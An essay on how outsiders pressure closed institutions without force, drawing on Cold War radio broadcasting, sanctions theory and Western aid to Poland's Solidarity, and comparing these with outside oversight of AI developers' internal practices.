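# Nonmilitary outside pressure on closed institutions, from Cold War broadcasting to AI developers

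## What closed institutions are and how outsiders can reach them

A closed institution is an organisation or state that controls information about its own conduct and can refuse outside inspection. Communist governments, professional bodies and private companies have all fitted that description. Outsiders have tried to change them without force by broadcasting to their subjects, sending money to their dissidents, shutting their members out of international associations, withholding loans and barring their goods. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face the same kinds of pressure.

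We call each of these means a lever. Writers on economic sanctions call the party applying pressure the sender and the party under pressure the target, and we use the same terms when the pressure is a radio programme or an expulsion. Insiders are the institution's members, staff or subjects, including dissenters. Oversight is the power of outsiders to see what an institution does and to require changes.

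### What makes an institution closed

A closed institution holds the records from which an outsider could judge it, can punish members who talk or legally bind them to silence, and can turn an inspector away or decide what the inspector sees. Each of these features protects the others. For instance, an inspector who cannot question staff freely has only the papers that management hands over.

South Africa under apartheid was a state with all three. Its government built a nuclear arsenal in secret, and scientists on the programme could write first-hand accounts only once the secret was out. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a study of bargaining over nuclear weapons, describes how South African leaders planned and carried out a strategy between 1989 and 1993 to conceal their past weapons work from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the international nuclear inspectorate. A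 profession can also be closed, as Soviet psychiatry was. Its hospitals held the files of the political dissidents they confined as patients, psychiatrists who disputed a dissident's diagnosis risked their careers and liberty, and foreign colleagues had no free access to the patients. A company has milder instruments, chiefly ownership of its records, confidentiality agreements with its staff and the right to decide who enters its premises.

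An institution can be partly closed, as AI developers are. Anyone can test a model that a developer sells, and developers publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. They also let in some testers. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new vulnerabilities. But outsiders cannot see for themselves how a developer trains its models, how it uses them internally before release, or what its incident records contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that the law covers only part of this. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice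 requires a description of how developers use their models, but neither specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose. Developers may also become more closed. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. An embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works within the company with access to its internal systems, can see more than other outsiders, but only if the company lets them in.

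### Access, conduct and control

Pressure on a closed institution can succeed in three ways, which are easily confused. Outsiders may gain access, meaning that they can inspect the institution. The institution may change its conduct. Or control may pass to different people. A concession is any change, full or partial, that the institution makes in response to pressure, and it may bring one of these outcomes without the others.

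South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons while hiding that it had ever built them, so its conduct changed well before outsiders had full access. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq admitted inspectors and destroyed its weapons programmes, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power. According to *When Do Threats Work?*, his government disclosed only as much as it believed its opponents already knew. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and its ruler stayed in power for another eight years.

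Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, reports that sanctions meant to destabilise a regime have failed more often than sanctions meant to defend human rights. He also separates economic from political success, since sanctions can badly damage a target's economy without achieving anything politically.

The word "success" is also ambiguous. In *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?*, Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz count sanctions as successful to the extent that they extract political concessions, but they acknowledge that pressure can also leave the target unable to continue its conduct. Some analysts think this happened to Iraq, because sanctions cut its revenue and blocked the materials it would have needed to build new weapons. Conduct changes in both cases, but a target that stopped only because it lacked the means may resume when it regains them.

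### Four routes of influence

Outsiders can inform insiders and the public. Broadcasts, leaked files and published test results give people facts that the institution withheld and let them know that others have heard the same. This achieves little unless someone in or around the institution can act on the facts. The institution can also jam, block or discredit the source. Publication also creates a record against which outsiders can check later claims, as Charnock and colleagues note.

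A second route is to give insiders resources, such as money, printing equipment, legal help or an income for people who have lost their jobs. Resources matter most where dissidents already exist but cannot fund their work. Outsiders have to get the resources past the authorities, who will call the recipients foreign agents if they find out.

Recognition is easier to give and to withdraw. A learned society can suspend a national association, a government can withhold diplomatic relations, and either can set conditions for restoring recognition. This works on people who value the standing they could lose. The risk for outsiders seeking access is that an expelled body has fewer occasions to meet its critics.

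Finally, outsiders can impose costs or deny market access, meaning permission to sell, raise capital or operate in a jurisdiction. How much this hurts depends on how well the target can replace what it is denied. The League of Nations' 1935 sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia did not cover oil, and Italy turned to stockpiling, austerity and other trade channels. In 2011 and 2012 the United States and the European Union tightened their measures against Iran by targeting payment channels to its central bank, where earlier enforcement had concentrated on ships carrying oil. Iacoviello credits that choice with closing off alternatives even though some countries kept trading with Iran.

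Informing and equipping insiders can work without any decision by the leadership, because both change what other people are able to do. Recognition and market access usually work by making leaders prefer giving way to holding out. In practice, the two kinds of pressure overlap. Sanctions against white-ruled Rhodesia, which began in 1965, also raised the morale of the internal opposition, which the government had not expected.

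### When a target gives way

A target concedes when it expects to lose more by holding out than by conceding. Let V be the value the target places on what it would give up, and S the damage the penalty would do. Let p be the probability that the penalty is imposed if the target holds out, and q the probability that it is imposed, or stays in place, even if the target concedes. The target's expected loss is pS if it holds out and V + qS if it concedes. It therefore concedes if pS > V + qS, or equivalently if (p − q)S > V.

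Suppose a regulator orders a company to open its incident records or lose a market. Opening the records would cost the company $40 million, and losing the market would cost it $100 million.

| What the company believes | p | q | Cost of holding out ($m) | Cost of conceding ($m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threat is serious and compliance ends it | 0.7 | 0 | 70 | 40 | Concedes |
| The regulator is probably bluffing | 0.3 | 0 | 30 | 40 | Holds out |
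| The threat is serious, but the ban may come anyway | 0.7 | 0.5 | 70 | 90 | Holds out |
| The threat is certain, and the ban will probably come anyway | 1.0 | 0.7 | 100 | 110 | Holds out |

With these figures, the gap between p and q has to exceed 0.4. The last row shows why a more frightening threat can work less well than a moderate one. The company is now sure that the regulator will punish defiance, but it also believes that complying would do little to reduce its risk of punishment. If the penalty were worth less than $40 million, even certain punishment for defiance would not be enough.

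The table leaves out an extra cost of granting access, which is the damage from whatever the inspectors find. If there is a one-in-four chance that the records expose a scandal that would cost the company $160 million, conceding costs another $40 million on average, and even the company in the first row holds out. *When Do Threats Work?* treats this fear as a general obstacle, because a target may expect its concession to reveal new misdeeds and so invite new threats. It describes a remedy, which is for the sender to share what it already knows with the target. Before the Libyan settlement of 2003, the United States and Britain privately showed Muammar Qaddafi's government intelligence from a black-market nuclear network, so that he could see how little a confession would add.

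The same inequality explains how threats fail. Hovi and colleagues distinguish threats that the target does not believe, threats too weak to outweigh the value of defiance, and threats that the target expects to be carried out whether or not it yields. They conclude that a target that judges all three correctly will either yield to the threat or never yield, so imposed sanctions can work only by correcting a mistake. (This is also one source of the selection effect, the distortion in tallies of sanctions that leave out successful threats.) In 1933, for example, a Soviet court convicted five British suspects in a sabotage and espionage case and imprisoned two. Britain imposed an embargo a week later and made clear that it would last only until the men were home. Talks had begun by June, the prisoners were free shortly afterwards, and both governments withdrew their measures. The Soviet government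 had apparently taken the threat for a bluff, although Hovi and colleagues infer this from the speed of the reversal and offer the case only as an illustration.

In their formal model, a target that yields late has already borne a share β of the full cost of the sanctions, S, so yielding saves it only (1 − β)S. It will yield only if that saving is larger than the benefit of carrying on. If the benefit is 40 and the full cost is 100, a target that has already borne more than 60 has no reason to yield.

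Targets can find it hard to believe that the penalty will end, particularly when the sender is strong. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes threats more credible and promises of restraint less so, because a powerful sender can easily make another demand. They tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imagined 2025 dispute with China. The researchers varied China's military strength and whether it had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam. Greater strength made China's threats more believable and its assurances less so, while a record of keeping the deal made its assurances more believable. Members of the public reading a scenario may not think like a cabinet under pressure, but records of real deliberations suggest a similar problem. By the later 1990s Saddam Hussein was telling his advisers that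 Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", which implied that admitting inspectors would not get the sanctions lifted.

Some concessions come without assurances. Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 under severe military threat, though nobody had promised it anything. But it conceded only in part and moved the programme into forms that were easier to deny, which is a poor result for an outsider seeking access.

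A sender can make relief credible by writing it into the penalty. Eaton and Engers (1990), in *Sanctions*, model a sender and a target who take turns setting policy. If sanctions stay in force whatever the target does, there is always an equilibrium in which the sender has no influence. If they instead lapse as soon as the target complies, the threat alone can extract concessions. A legislature can arrange this by instructing the executive to lift a measure once the target has met a stated condition. Their example is the Jackson Amendment, an American law that tied favourable trade terms to free emigration.

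### Four tests of cause

None of this shows that pressure caused a given change. Hovi and colleagues count compliance as a success only if the target complied because it expected sanctions otherwise, and they concede that this is hard to demonstrate. The usual method for single cases is process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) defines as systematically examining diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's hypotheses. Four tests are useful for closed institutions.

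Timing is the easiest test to apply. The pressure has to come before the change, but it starts when the target learns of the threat, which may be long before any penalty. In Collier's terms this is a hoop test, which means that failing it rules out a hypothesis, while passing it lends the hypothesis only weak support.

The next test is whether the concession matches the demand. In 1933 Britain wanted its prisoners back and got them, and the embargo ended when they left. Pressure is a less likely explanation when a target changes something nobody had asked about, or changes it in a way the sender had not proposed.

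Rival explanations need the most work. South Africa gave up its bomb after years of sanctions, but *When Do Threats Work?* finds a sufficient explanation in the white government's wish not to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority successor. Rival explanations can also be compatible, as Collier stresses in a 2019 addendum to his article. Some historians attribute the end of white rule in Rhodesia to guerrilla war and the loss of South African support, while others agree but argue that sanctions helped cause both.

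The last test is testimony or archives from inside. Blatter (2012), in *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, calls evidence of what the actors perceived and wanted "confessions". Some of this evidence is more candid than the rest. Tapes of Saddam Hussein's meetings record what he told his advisers when he had no outside audience to persuade, whereas officials interviewed about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran often spoke to defend or attack it. The Libyan government's archives may not have survived the 2011 civil war, and the account of Qaddafi's reasoning relies on American and British negotiators. The test is harder to apply to an institution that is still closed, because the institution controls the minutes that could settle the question.

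## Western radio broadcasts to the Soviet bloc

During the Cold War, the communist governments of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe controlled the legal press and broadcasting in their countries. Western governments could not change that, but for four decades they transmitted across the border in the local languages. Researchers have unusually good evidence on these broadcasts because several of the target governments' archives opened after 1989, and because hills and distance kept some Western signals out of certain areas, which can serve as a comparison group.

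Much of the archival evidence appears in the Hoover Institution's *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*, the report of a 2004 conference where historians presented party and secret-police documents. Some of the speakers had worked for the stations, which is a reason to treat their conclusions with caution.

### Four stations

The Voice of America (VOA), the US government's official station, began in February 1942 and moved from the State Department to the new US Information Agency in 1953. Its charter called for "accurate, objective and comprehensive" news, but officials sometimes interfered. During the Cuban missile crisis, a senior officer sat in the newsroom and cleared all copy on Cuba. The Nixon administration, seeking better relations with Moscow, pressed the station not to broadcast excerpts from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *Gulag Archipelago*.

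The BBC tried not to follow any government's line, including Britain's, and kept out of local quarrels. Audiences in the bloc trusted it more than any other Western station and often used it to check what they had heard elsewhere. Eugeniusz Smolar, a speaker at the 2004 conference, thought its detachment also made it ineffective at bringing about change. In the later 1970s, the BBC began to use information from the new opposition groups in Poland and Czechoslovakia.

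Radio Free Europe (RFE) and Radio Liberty (RL) were surrogate stations, which imitated the domestic stations that listeners would have had in a free country. The Truman administration planned RFE's parent committee in 1948 mainly to give exiled politicians a livelihood, and broadcasting was not among its first aims. RFE went on air on 4 July 1950 with services for Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania, and RL began broadcasting to the Soviet Union on 1 March 1953. The two merged in 1976, and by 1991 the US Congress was financing the merged station.

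RFE's national services wrote their own scripts, and managers usually checked political programmes only after they had aired. This made the programmes livelier, but it also gave exiles considerable freedom to settle scores. One early RL broadcaster deliberately pronounced Nikita Khrushchev's name with a sneer. Boris Shub guided the station away from this style, and its broadcasters began to say "our country". He argued that the average Soviet listener was proud of defeating Nazi Germany, still respected Lenin and distrusted émigrés.

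RL's staff listened to local stations across the Soviet Union and rebroadcast their stories nationally, so that people in one region could learn what had happened in another. After someone smuggled out Khrushchev's secret 1956 speech denouncing Stalin's crimes, RL broadcast it to the whole country. Later it read out samizdat, the self-published texts that dissidents such as Andrei Sakharov and Solzhenitsyn circulated, and banned fiction such as Boris Pasternak's *Doctor Zhivago*. The broadcasts could bring these texts to people who knew no dissidents, much as staff at an AI company can learn from a press leak what colleagues on another team have seen. VOA invited exiled writers to read their own banned work, which undercut the official claim that such people had faded into obscurity in the West.

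### How many people listened

Western broadcasters could not run surveys inside the Soviet Union, so from 1972 to 1990 RL's research unit collected interviews with more than 50,000 Soviet citizens travelling abroad. It used a computer simulation developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to project their answers onto the adult population. R. Eugene Parta reported in a study for the Hoover Institution (2007) that about a quarter of Soviet adults heard a Western station in a given week between 1978 and 1990. VOA reached around 15 per cent, the BBC and RL between 5 and 10 per cent each, and West Germany's Deutsche Welle between 2 and 5 per cent.

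Travellers were not a random sample. The simulation could correct for age or education, but correcting for opinions is harder, and the bias could run either way. The authorities may have preferred to let loyal citizens out, while people curious about the West may have tried hardest to go. RL also had an interest in finding a large audience. Parta compared the figures with interviews of about 25,000 Jewish emigrants, with unofficial Soviet polls and with the first surveys that Western clients could commission inside the country. The results broadly agreed, and the later surveys suggested that 30 to 40 per cent of adults had heard Western radio at some time during the Cold War. He does not claim that this is formal statistical proof.

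The Soviet Academy of Sciences was meanwhile studying the same audience in six cities. In the 1960s its researchers saw no serious competition from foreign radio, but in the 1970s they found that more than half of the urban population listened with some regularity. In the Soviet surveys, 69 per cent of listeners tuned in for music, 45 per cent for international news and 38 per cent for news of their own country. The travellers RL surveyed put information first, possibly because young people, who liked the music, seldom travelled abroad. Some 37 per cent of respondents told the Soviet researchers that they fully or somewhat trusted Western programmes, and 32 per cent said they did not. The researchers were so surprised that they doubted the result.

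In Poland, the pollsters became unreliable. The state polling centre, OBOP, sent the party leadership secret estimates of Radio Free Europe's audience, and a military academy separately surveyed conscripts.

| Year | OBOP: Polish adults listening to RFE | Military academy: conscripts listening to RFE |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 20% | – |
| 1979 | 31% | 44% |
| 1980 | 48%, later "recalculated" as 15% | – |
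| 1981 | 53% | 67% |
| 1982 | 49% | – |
| 1983 | about 16% | 51% |
| 1985 | 13% | – |

It is hard to believe that listening among adults fell by two-thirds in a single year while half of all conscripts were still listening, even allowing for conscripts being younger than the population as a whole. Lechosław Gawlikowski, who studied the files, concluded that OBOP worked free of political interference only in 1980 and 1981, and afterwards deliberately lowered the figures it sent to senior party officials. From interviews with travellers, RFE estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of Polish adults listened regularly in most years, and nearly 70 per cent after the government imposed martial law in December 1981.

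The large audience also did not necessarily believe the broadcasts. Smolar recalled that many Poles in the 1960s distrusted RFE almost as much as the state media and assumed that the truth lay somewhere between them.

### What jamming cost and what it proves

Medium-wave radio signals carry for hundreds of miles, which was not far enough to cover the Soviet Union from the West. Western stations therefore used shortwave, which bounces off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and can travel from Spain to Moscow. The Soviet authorities jammed these broadcasts by transmitting loud noise on the same frequencies. When the stations added transmitters and frequencies, the authorities added jammers, eventually building some 3,000 against about 150 Western transmitters.

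Jamming in Poland began in 1950, and Stalin expanded it the next year, apparently without consulting the Polish government. Coverage was still incomplete in the week after his death in 1953, when jammers blocked Western programmes overall across 82 per cent of the country but Radio Free Europe across only 60 per cent. Jamming from Polish soil ended in 1956 after protesters in Poznań burned the equipment.

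The Soviet Union stopped jamming VOA and the BBC in June 1963, resumed in August 1968 when Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, stopped again in 1973, resumed during the Polish crisis of the early 1980s and stopped for good in 1987. It jammed RL continuously until the night of 21 November 1988, when the jamming stopped so abruptly that the station's engineers assumed it would resume.

After jamming ended, Radio Liberty's weekly audience rose from between 5 and 10 per cent of adults to 15 or 16 per cent, about 35 million people. This suggests that jamming had kept away at least a third of the potential audience, and perhaps two-thirds. The estimate is probably too high, because Mikhail Gorbachev was relaxing censorship at the same time and people had less to fear from being overheard.

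A government that spends so much on jamming evidently believes that the broadcasts matter, but it may be wrong. East German officials spent years trying to suppress West German television before concluding that it kept people content. Jamming also followed diplomacy. Moscow stopped jamming VOA when relations with Washington improved, although nothing suggests that Soviet citizens had become harder to influence. Czechoslovakia jammed RFE until early 1989 but largely left other foreign stations alone after 1968, so VOA could fill much of RFE's role there by interviewing opposition leaders. The jamming most clearly suggests that these governments feared detailed news about their own countries more than foreign news.

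Their other countermeasures support the same conclusion. In the early 1950s Polish courts sentenced people caught listening to RFE to months of hard labour, and in some cases two years. Romania's secret police, the Securitate, set up a unit called "Ether" in June 1980 to watch RFE's listeners, and by the end of the decade it was also watching people who might intend to listen. Nestor Ratesh, who examined the Romanian files, reported that in July 1978 Nicolae Ceaușescu had ordered the death of Noel Bernard, the director of RFE's Romanian service. Bernard died in the 1980s, and the files appear to indicate that he was killed deliberately, though Ratesh does not consider the matter settled.

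### Hungary in 1956

The most serious charge against Radio Free Europe (RFE) is that it led Hungarians to expect Western help in their revolt of 1956. RFE's guidelines forbade incitement to violence and promises of imminent liberation. American policy was less clear. Strategy papers from 1950 onwards called for destabilising the Soviet bloc, but broadcasters were told not to set off mass uprisings. James Conant, the US High Commissioner in Germany, described the aim as "keeping the pot boiling".

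István Rév, a historian of the period, thinks a halt in jamming may have helped persuade Hungarians that Western help was on the way, apart from anything RFE broadcast. On 24 October 1956, the second day of the revolution, the head of Budapest's secret jamming site ordered jamming stations across the country to shut down and shred their papers. Listeners suddenly heard RFE, based in Munich, without interference. For years the noise had reminded them that the authorities were present even in their homes, and its absence suggested that the authorities had gone. No Western troops came, thousands died, and the jamming resumed in the spring of 1957.

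He was interpreting what silence meant to frightened people, and his account does not clear RFE of responsibility for its scripts. But it does show that the wording of the scripts cannot settle the dispute, because people in the middle of a revolt had reason to treat an American-backed station as a guide to American intentions, whatever its guidelines ruled out. Poland had its own crisis that year, and communist leaders there later credited RFE with not making matters worse.

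### Officials and state media

Polish leaders received transcripts of RFE's broadcasts every day. Jane Curry, drawing on interviews with forty senior communist officials, found that Władysław Gomułka and Wojciech Jaruzelski read them closely, partly to learn what was happening in their own country. They demanded action on problems RFE had raised and turned against officials it had praised. Edward Gierek, who led the party for most of the 1970s and wanted Western loans, took little notice.

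Party members who opposed a pending decision would leak it to RFE in the hope of stopping it. But in the 1980s, leaders sometimes made a decision simply to prove an RFE prediction wrong. Curry's interviewees said the broadcasts had not affected the largest decisions, such as martial law. Retired officials have a motive to deny that a foreign station influenced them, so their testimony is more persuasive when they admit to smaller effects.

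Soviet media changed in ways that made them more competitive with foreign radio. In July 1965 the party journal *Kommunist* warned that foreign radio was carrying alien views into the country, and articles urging better news coverage followed. The domestic station Mayak, founded in 1964, already combined news with popular music along Western lines, and the authorities also used its signal for jamming. A magazine that rebutted foreign broadcasts appeared in 1966, and the modernised television news programme *Vremya* in January 1968. Parta's *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR* (Hoover Institution, 2007) describes foreign competition as one of several causes of these reforms, which the party's own complaints about foreign radio make credible. Of the three outcomes, this was a change of conduct without any change of control, and its purpose was to win the audience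 back.

Radio had more direct effects when listeners could act on what they heard. After the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986, Czechoslovak state media said nothing for three days, did not admit to a "moderate increase of radioactivity" until 5 May, and never gave health instructions. In polls, nearly half of Czechoslovaks reported protecting themselves, for instance by consuming less milk and fewer vegetables. They got this advice from Western stations.

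During the attempted coup of August 1991, Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, relied on RL for news of conditions around the country. According to the Hoover Institution, Yeltsin ordered the authorities on 27 August to let RL open a permanent bureau in Moscow. The order gave RL full access, but it came when control was already passing to new people.

### Comparing places with and without a signal

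This evidence does not show how the broadcasts affected opinion. Liberal citizens listened most, but they may have been liberal before they started listening. Parta acknowledges that before the late 1980s, radio may have done little more than reinforce the views of the roughly one in eight urban adults who were already highly critical of the system.

A natural experiment can avoid this problem if chance or geography determines who receives a broadcast. In East Germany, hills and distance cut most of the Dresden district off from West German television. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used a once-classified survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter of 1988–89. In Dresden, 64 per cent said they never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in the seven other districts surveyed.

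Their simplest estimate divides one difference by another:

effect of watching = (average support elsewhere − average support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

Among those who answered the viewing question, about 32 per cent in Dresden and 98 per cent elsewhere watched at least occasionally, a difference of 66 percentage points. People elsewhere also felt more attached to East Germany, by roughly 0.14 points on a four-point scale. Dividing 0.14 by 0.66 gives an estimated effect of watching of a little over 0.2 points. This estimate applies to people who would watch with a signal but not without one.

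Watching television raised agreement with three pro-regime statements by 0.19 to 0.26 points, or 11 to 15 per cent of the average answer, after controls for age, sex, parents' occupations and other characteristics. Without these controls, viewers and non-viewers did not differ significantly. Viewers were also 0.4 points happier with their leisure on a five-point scale, so Kern and Hainmueller conclude that television worked mainly as an escape.

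Applications to emigrate fit this reading. In the Dresden district, counties without West German television averaged 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents a year between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.82 in counties with full or partial reception. Officials in the town of Weissenberg reported that residents had withdrawn all their applications after installing an illegal satellite dish. They had reason to exaggerate because they wanted to keep the dish. But the party leadership accepted such reports, and in August 1988 it legalised almost all private dishes.

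The method assumes that living in Dresden affected opinions only through television. Kern and Hainmueller show that the district resembled the others in living conditions and in its 1946 votes, and that East Germans moved across a county border only about once in a lifetime. But people in Dresden knew that most of the country could watch, and they may have resented being left out. If so, part of the measured benefit of television reflects that resentment. The survey also covered only young people.

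Protest is a harder test, because it requires people to act. In theory, news of one successful demonstration should encourage others by showing people that many of their neighbours share their views. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015), in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television on protest*, used terrain and transmitter data to model signal strength across East Germany, then compared the chance of a protest in counties with and without reception. Their data covered 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, taken largely from police and secret-police records. After allowing for more than 20 local characteristics, they found no effect. Their own account, Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015), adds that the result held when they allowed for protest spreading between neighbouring counties and when they looked separately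 at the period before the Berlin Wall fell. Kern had reached the same conclusion in an earlier article, which The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) summarises.

Participants at the Hoover Institution conference heard that RIAS, the American station in Berlin, had sped up the East German uprising of June 1953 by spreading word of the strikes. In *Mass media and the diffusion of collective action in authoritarian regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff (2018) compared towns with stronger and weaker RIAS signals and found no evidence for this. They suggest that personal ties probably did more.

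The one favourable result concerns RL. In *Essays on political economy*, a 2016 doctoral thesis, Garcia-Arenas studied the Russian presidential election of 1991. He estimated how easily each electoral district could receive the station by using local differences in the ionosphere, which affect shortwave reception but arise for reasons unrelated to politics. He found that better reception increased votes for Yeltsin and reduced support for the communists, and he backed the result with survey evidence and placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist. However, a statistically significant effect can be small, and this one does not establish that RL decided the election.

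### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | Source of influence | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kern and Hainmueller | West German television | Young people's support for the regime, 1988–89 | Higher with television |
| Crabtree and colleagues | West German television | Protest, 1989–90 | No effect found |
| Crabtree and colleagues | RIAS radio | Spread of protest, 1953 | No effect found |
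| Garcia-Arenas | Radio Liberty | Presidential vote, 1991 | More votes for Yeltsin |

Content explains part of the difference. West German television carried serious political news, but East Germans watched it mainly for entertainment, and this escape made the regime easier to bear. Radio Liberty concentrated on Soviet affairs, and people who listened despite the jamming mostly wanted information.

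Some of these outcomes also required people to take greater risks than others. A protester in 1953 or early October 1989 risked prison or worse, while a Russian voter in 1991 only had to mark a ballot and had an opposition candidate to choose. News can influence a vote more easily than it can overcome fear. Bulgaria had no credible opposition until the late 1980s, so listeners there had little to join even when RFE's programmes improved.

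The protest studies could also miss an effect that reached the whole country. If people in Leipzig saw a demonstration on West German television and telephoned relatives in Dresden, people in both cities would know about it, and a comparison between the cities would show no effect. Adjusting for spread between neighbouring counties only partly corrects for this. The findings are evidence against the claim that a household had to receive West German television itself to join the protests, but they are weaker evidence about what would have happened without any West German television.

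Direct contact may have done more than television, since a visitor can answer questions and give a household a personal connection to the West. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make visits by West Germans easier, but it loosened the rules more in some districts than in others. Stegmann (2018), in *The Support for Authoritarian Regimes*, found that districts with looser rules received more visitors and saw more protest during the democratic transition.

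Soviet opinion of Solidarity, the Polish trade union that challenged communist rule in 1980 and 1981, shows another limit of the broadcasts. Western stations helped turn listeners against the official accounts of Afghanistan and Chernobyl, but their extensive coverage of Solidarity did not have this effect. Soviet media presented the union as a threat to Soviet security, and much of the public accepted this. Outside information is least effective when an institution can persuade its members that the outsiders endanger them too.

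Foreign broadcasting continued after the Cold War. In 2008 the United States spent almost $700 million on it, including on Radio and TV Martí, its stations for Cuba. Kern and Hainmueller warn that audiences for such stations may care more about entertainment than politics. Music and light programmes attract listeners who would ignore the news, but they may also make life under the regime more tolerable.

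## Money, political support and sanctions in Poland, 1981–1989

Western broadcasts gave Poles news that their government withheld. During the 1980s, Western governments and trade unions also sent the Polish opposition money and equipment, treated its leaders as representatives of the country, and imposed sanctions on the government that had outlawed them. These measures overlapped, so it is hard to say what each one achieved.

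The opposition centred on Solidarity, a trade union that grew out of a strike at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk in August 1980. The government accepted independent unions on 31 August, and within weeks Solidarity had almost ten million members. Dockers abroad had refused to handle Polish ships, but foreign money came too late to explain this success. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, set up its Polish Workers Aid Fund only in September. Edmund Muskie, the US secretary of state, warned the federation's president, Lane Kirkland, that Moscow might use the fund as a pretext to invade.

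On the night of 12–13 December 1981, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the Polish leader, declared martial law. Police arrested Solidarity's chairman, Lech Wałęsa, and most of the union's other leaders. Those who escaped went underground or stayed abroad.

### Demands and concessions

The United States publicly sought to have Jaruzelski lift martial law, free all political prisoners, and reopen talks with Solidarity and the Catholic Church (National Security Archive, 2001). The AFL-CIO wanted the sanctions to stay until Solidarity was legal again. In November 1983, Poland demanded that the United States drop the sanctions, stop its "propaganda aggression" (presumably the Polish-language radio broadcasts), and pay $15 billion in compensation.

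| Date | Polish government | United States |
|---|---|---|
| December 1981 | Declares martial law | Cancels a $100 million farm credit, suspends debt talks, bars Polish flights and fishing |
| October 1982 | Abolishes Solidarity by law | Withdraws most-favoured-nation status, which gave Polish goods normal tariffs |
| July 1983 | Lifts martial law, keeps Solidarity illegal | Eases some sanctions within four months |
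| July 1984 | Announces an amnesty | Restores flights and scientific exchanges |
| Mid-1986 | Captures the head of the underground two days after winning membership of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Has by then dropped its objection to Polish membership |
| September 1986 | Completes the release of most political prisoners, including the best known | Waits, then lifts the last sanctions in February 1987 |
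| 1988–89 | Negotiates with Solidarity, legalises it and holds partly free elections | Has no sanctions left to lift |

The last row covers the largest concessions. After strikes in the spring and summer of 1988, the interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, began meeting Wałęsa in secret. The formal Round Table talks ran from 6 February to 5 April 1989. In the June elections Solidarity won all 161 seats it could contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 seats in the new Senate. On 24 August, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Solidarity adviser, became the first non-communist to lead an Eastern European government since the Second World War. Jaruzelski stayed on as president, and communists kept the defence and interior ministries.

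### Where the money came from

American union members gave about $500,000, roughly half of it before martial law. From 1984 most of the open funding came from the US Congress through the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a non-governmental body that makes grants with public money. In *Émigré Networks, the National Endowment for Democracy, and American Support to Solidarność* (2009), the historian Gregory Domber reconstructed the amounts from the records of the endowment, the unions and Polish-American groups. By his count, the endowment spent under $500,000 on Poland in 1984, just over $900,000 in 1986, about $1.9 million a year in 1987 and 1988, and $3.3 million in 1989, with a six-year total of just under $10 million.

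Most of the additional $4 million that admirers credit to the AFL-CIO is the same U.S. government money. According to AFT's *Surviving the Underground* (2005), an extract from Arch Puddington's biography of Kirkland, the federation passed on $1.7 million in NED grants and two special congressional allocations of $1 million each, and raised only the original half-million dollars itself.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) spent more than either. Reagan approved its programme, codenamed QRHELPFUL, in early November 1982, almost eleven months after martial law began. The following figures come from Seth Jones's history of the programme, as cited by Tomasz Kozłowski of Poland's Institute of National Remembrance. The programme cost about $20 million between 1983 and 1991, while the United States spent about $5 billion supporting the Afghan mujahideen. Of the $2 million for 1983, $600,000 went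 on communications equipment, $300,000 on printing materials and $100,000 on prisoners' families. Most of the rest paid for propaganda and for Solidarity members living abroad.

European unions also contributed. About $1 million in French money did much to get Solidarity's Brussels office started. Domber estimates that Americans supplied between half and two-thirds of all foreign money reaching Poland, not counting CIA money.

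### How it crossed the border

Nearly all the people who moved the aid were Poles. Mirosław Chojecki, who had founded an underground publishing house in the 1970s, ran smuggling for the Brussels office, which opened in July 1982. He had printing presses taken apart and hid the pieces with sympathetic drivers delivering Church relief supplies. Irena Lasota, an émigré in New York and later Paris, emptied containers of chocolate syrup and refilled them with printing ink. She also sent cash with couriers, who usually carried about $500 each to limit the loss if one was arrested. One early courier, the historian Andrzej Paczkowski, could travel because he was president of the Polish mountaineers' association and the relatively lenient sports ministry held his passport.

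The AFL-CIO opened a second route because it thought Brussels was neglecting some regions. Mirosław Dominczyk, a former Solidarity leader from Kielce, bought used presses in London and taught visiting Polish printers to assemble them, so he could ship the parts separately. A bus driver carried equipment to Warsaw and left his keys at an agreed spot, which let him avoid meeting the people who unloaded it. The CIA worked through Sweden, where its partners relabelled crates as tractor parts or fish products.

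Police intercepted some of this aid. They once stopped three trucks carrying 14 duplicating machines and thousands of stencils, and displayed the haul in a sports stadium for the television news. Bogdan Borusewicz, a Solidarity leader who later served on a parliamentary inquiry into the security services, believed almost all the cash had arrived.

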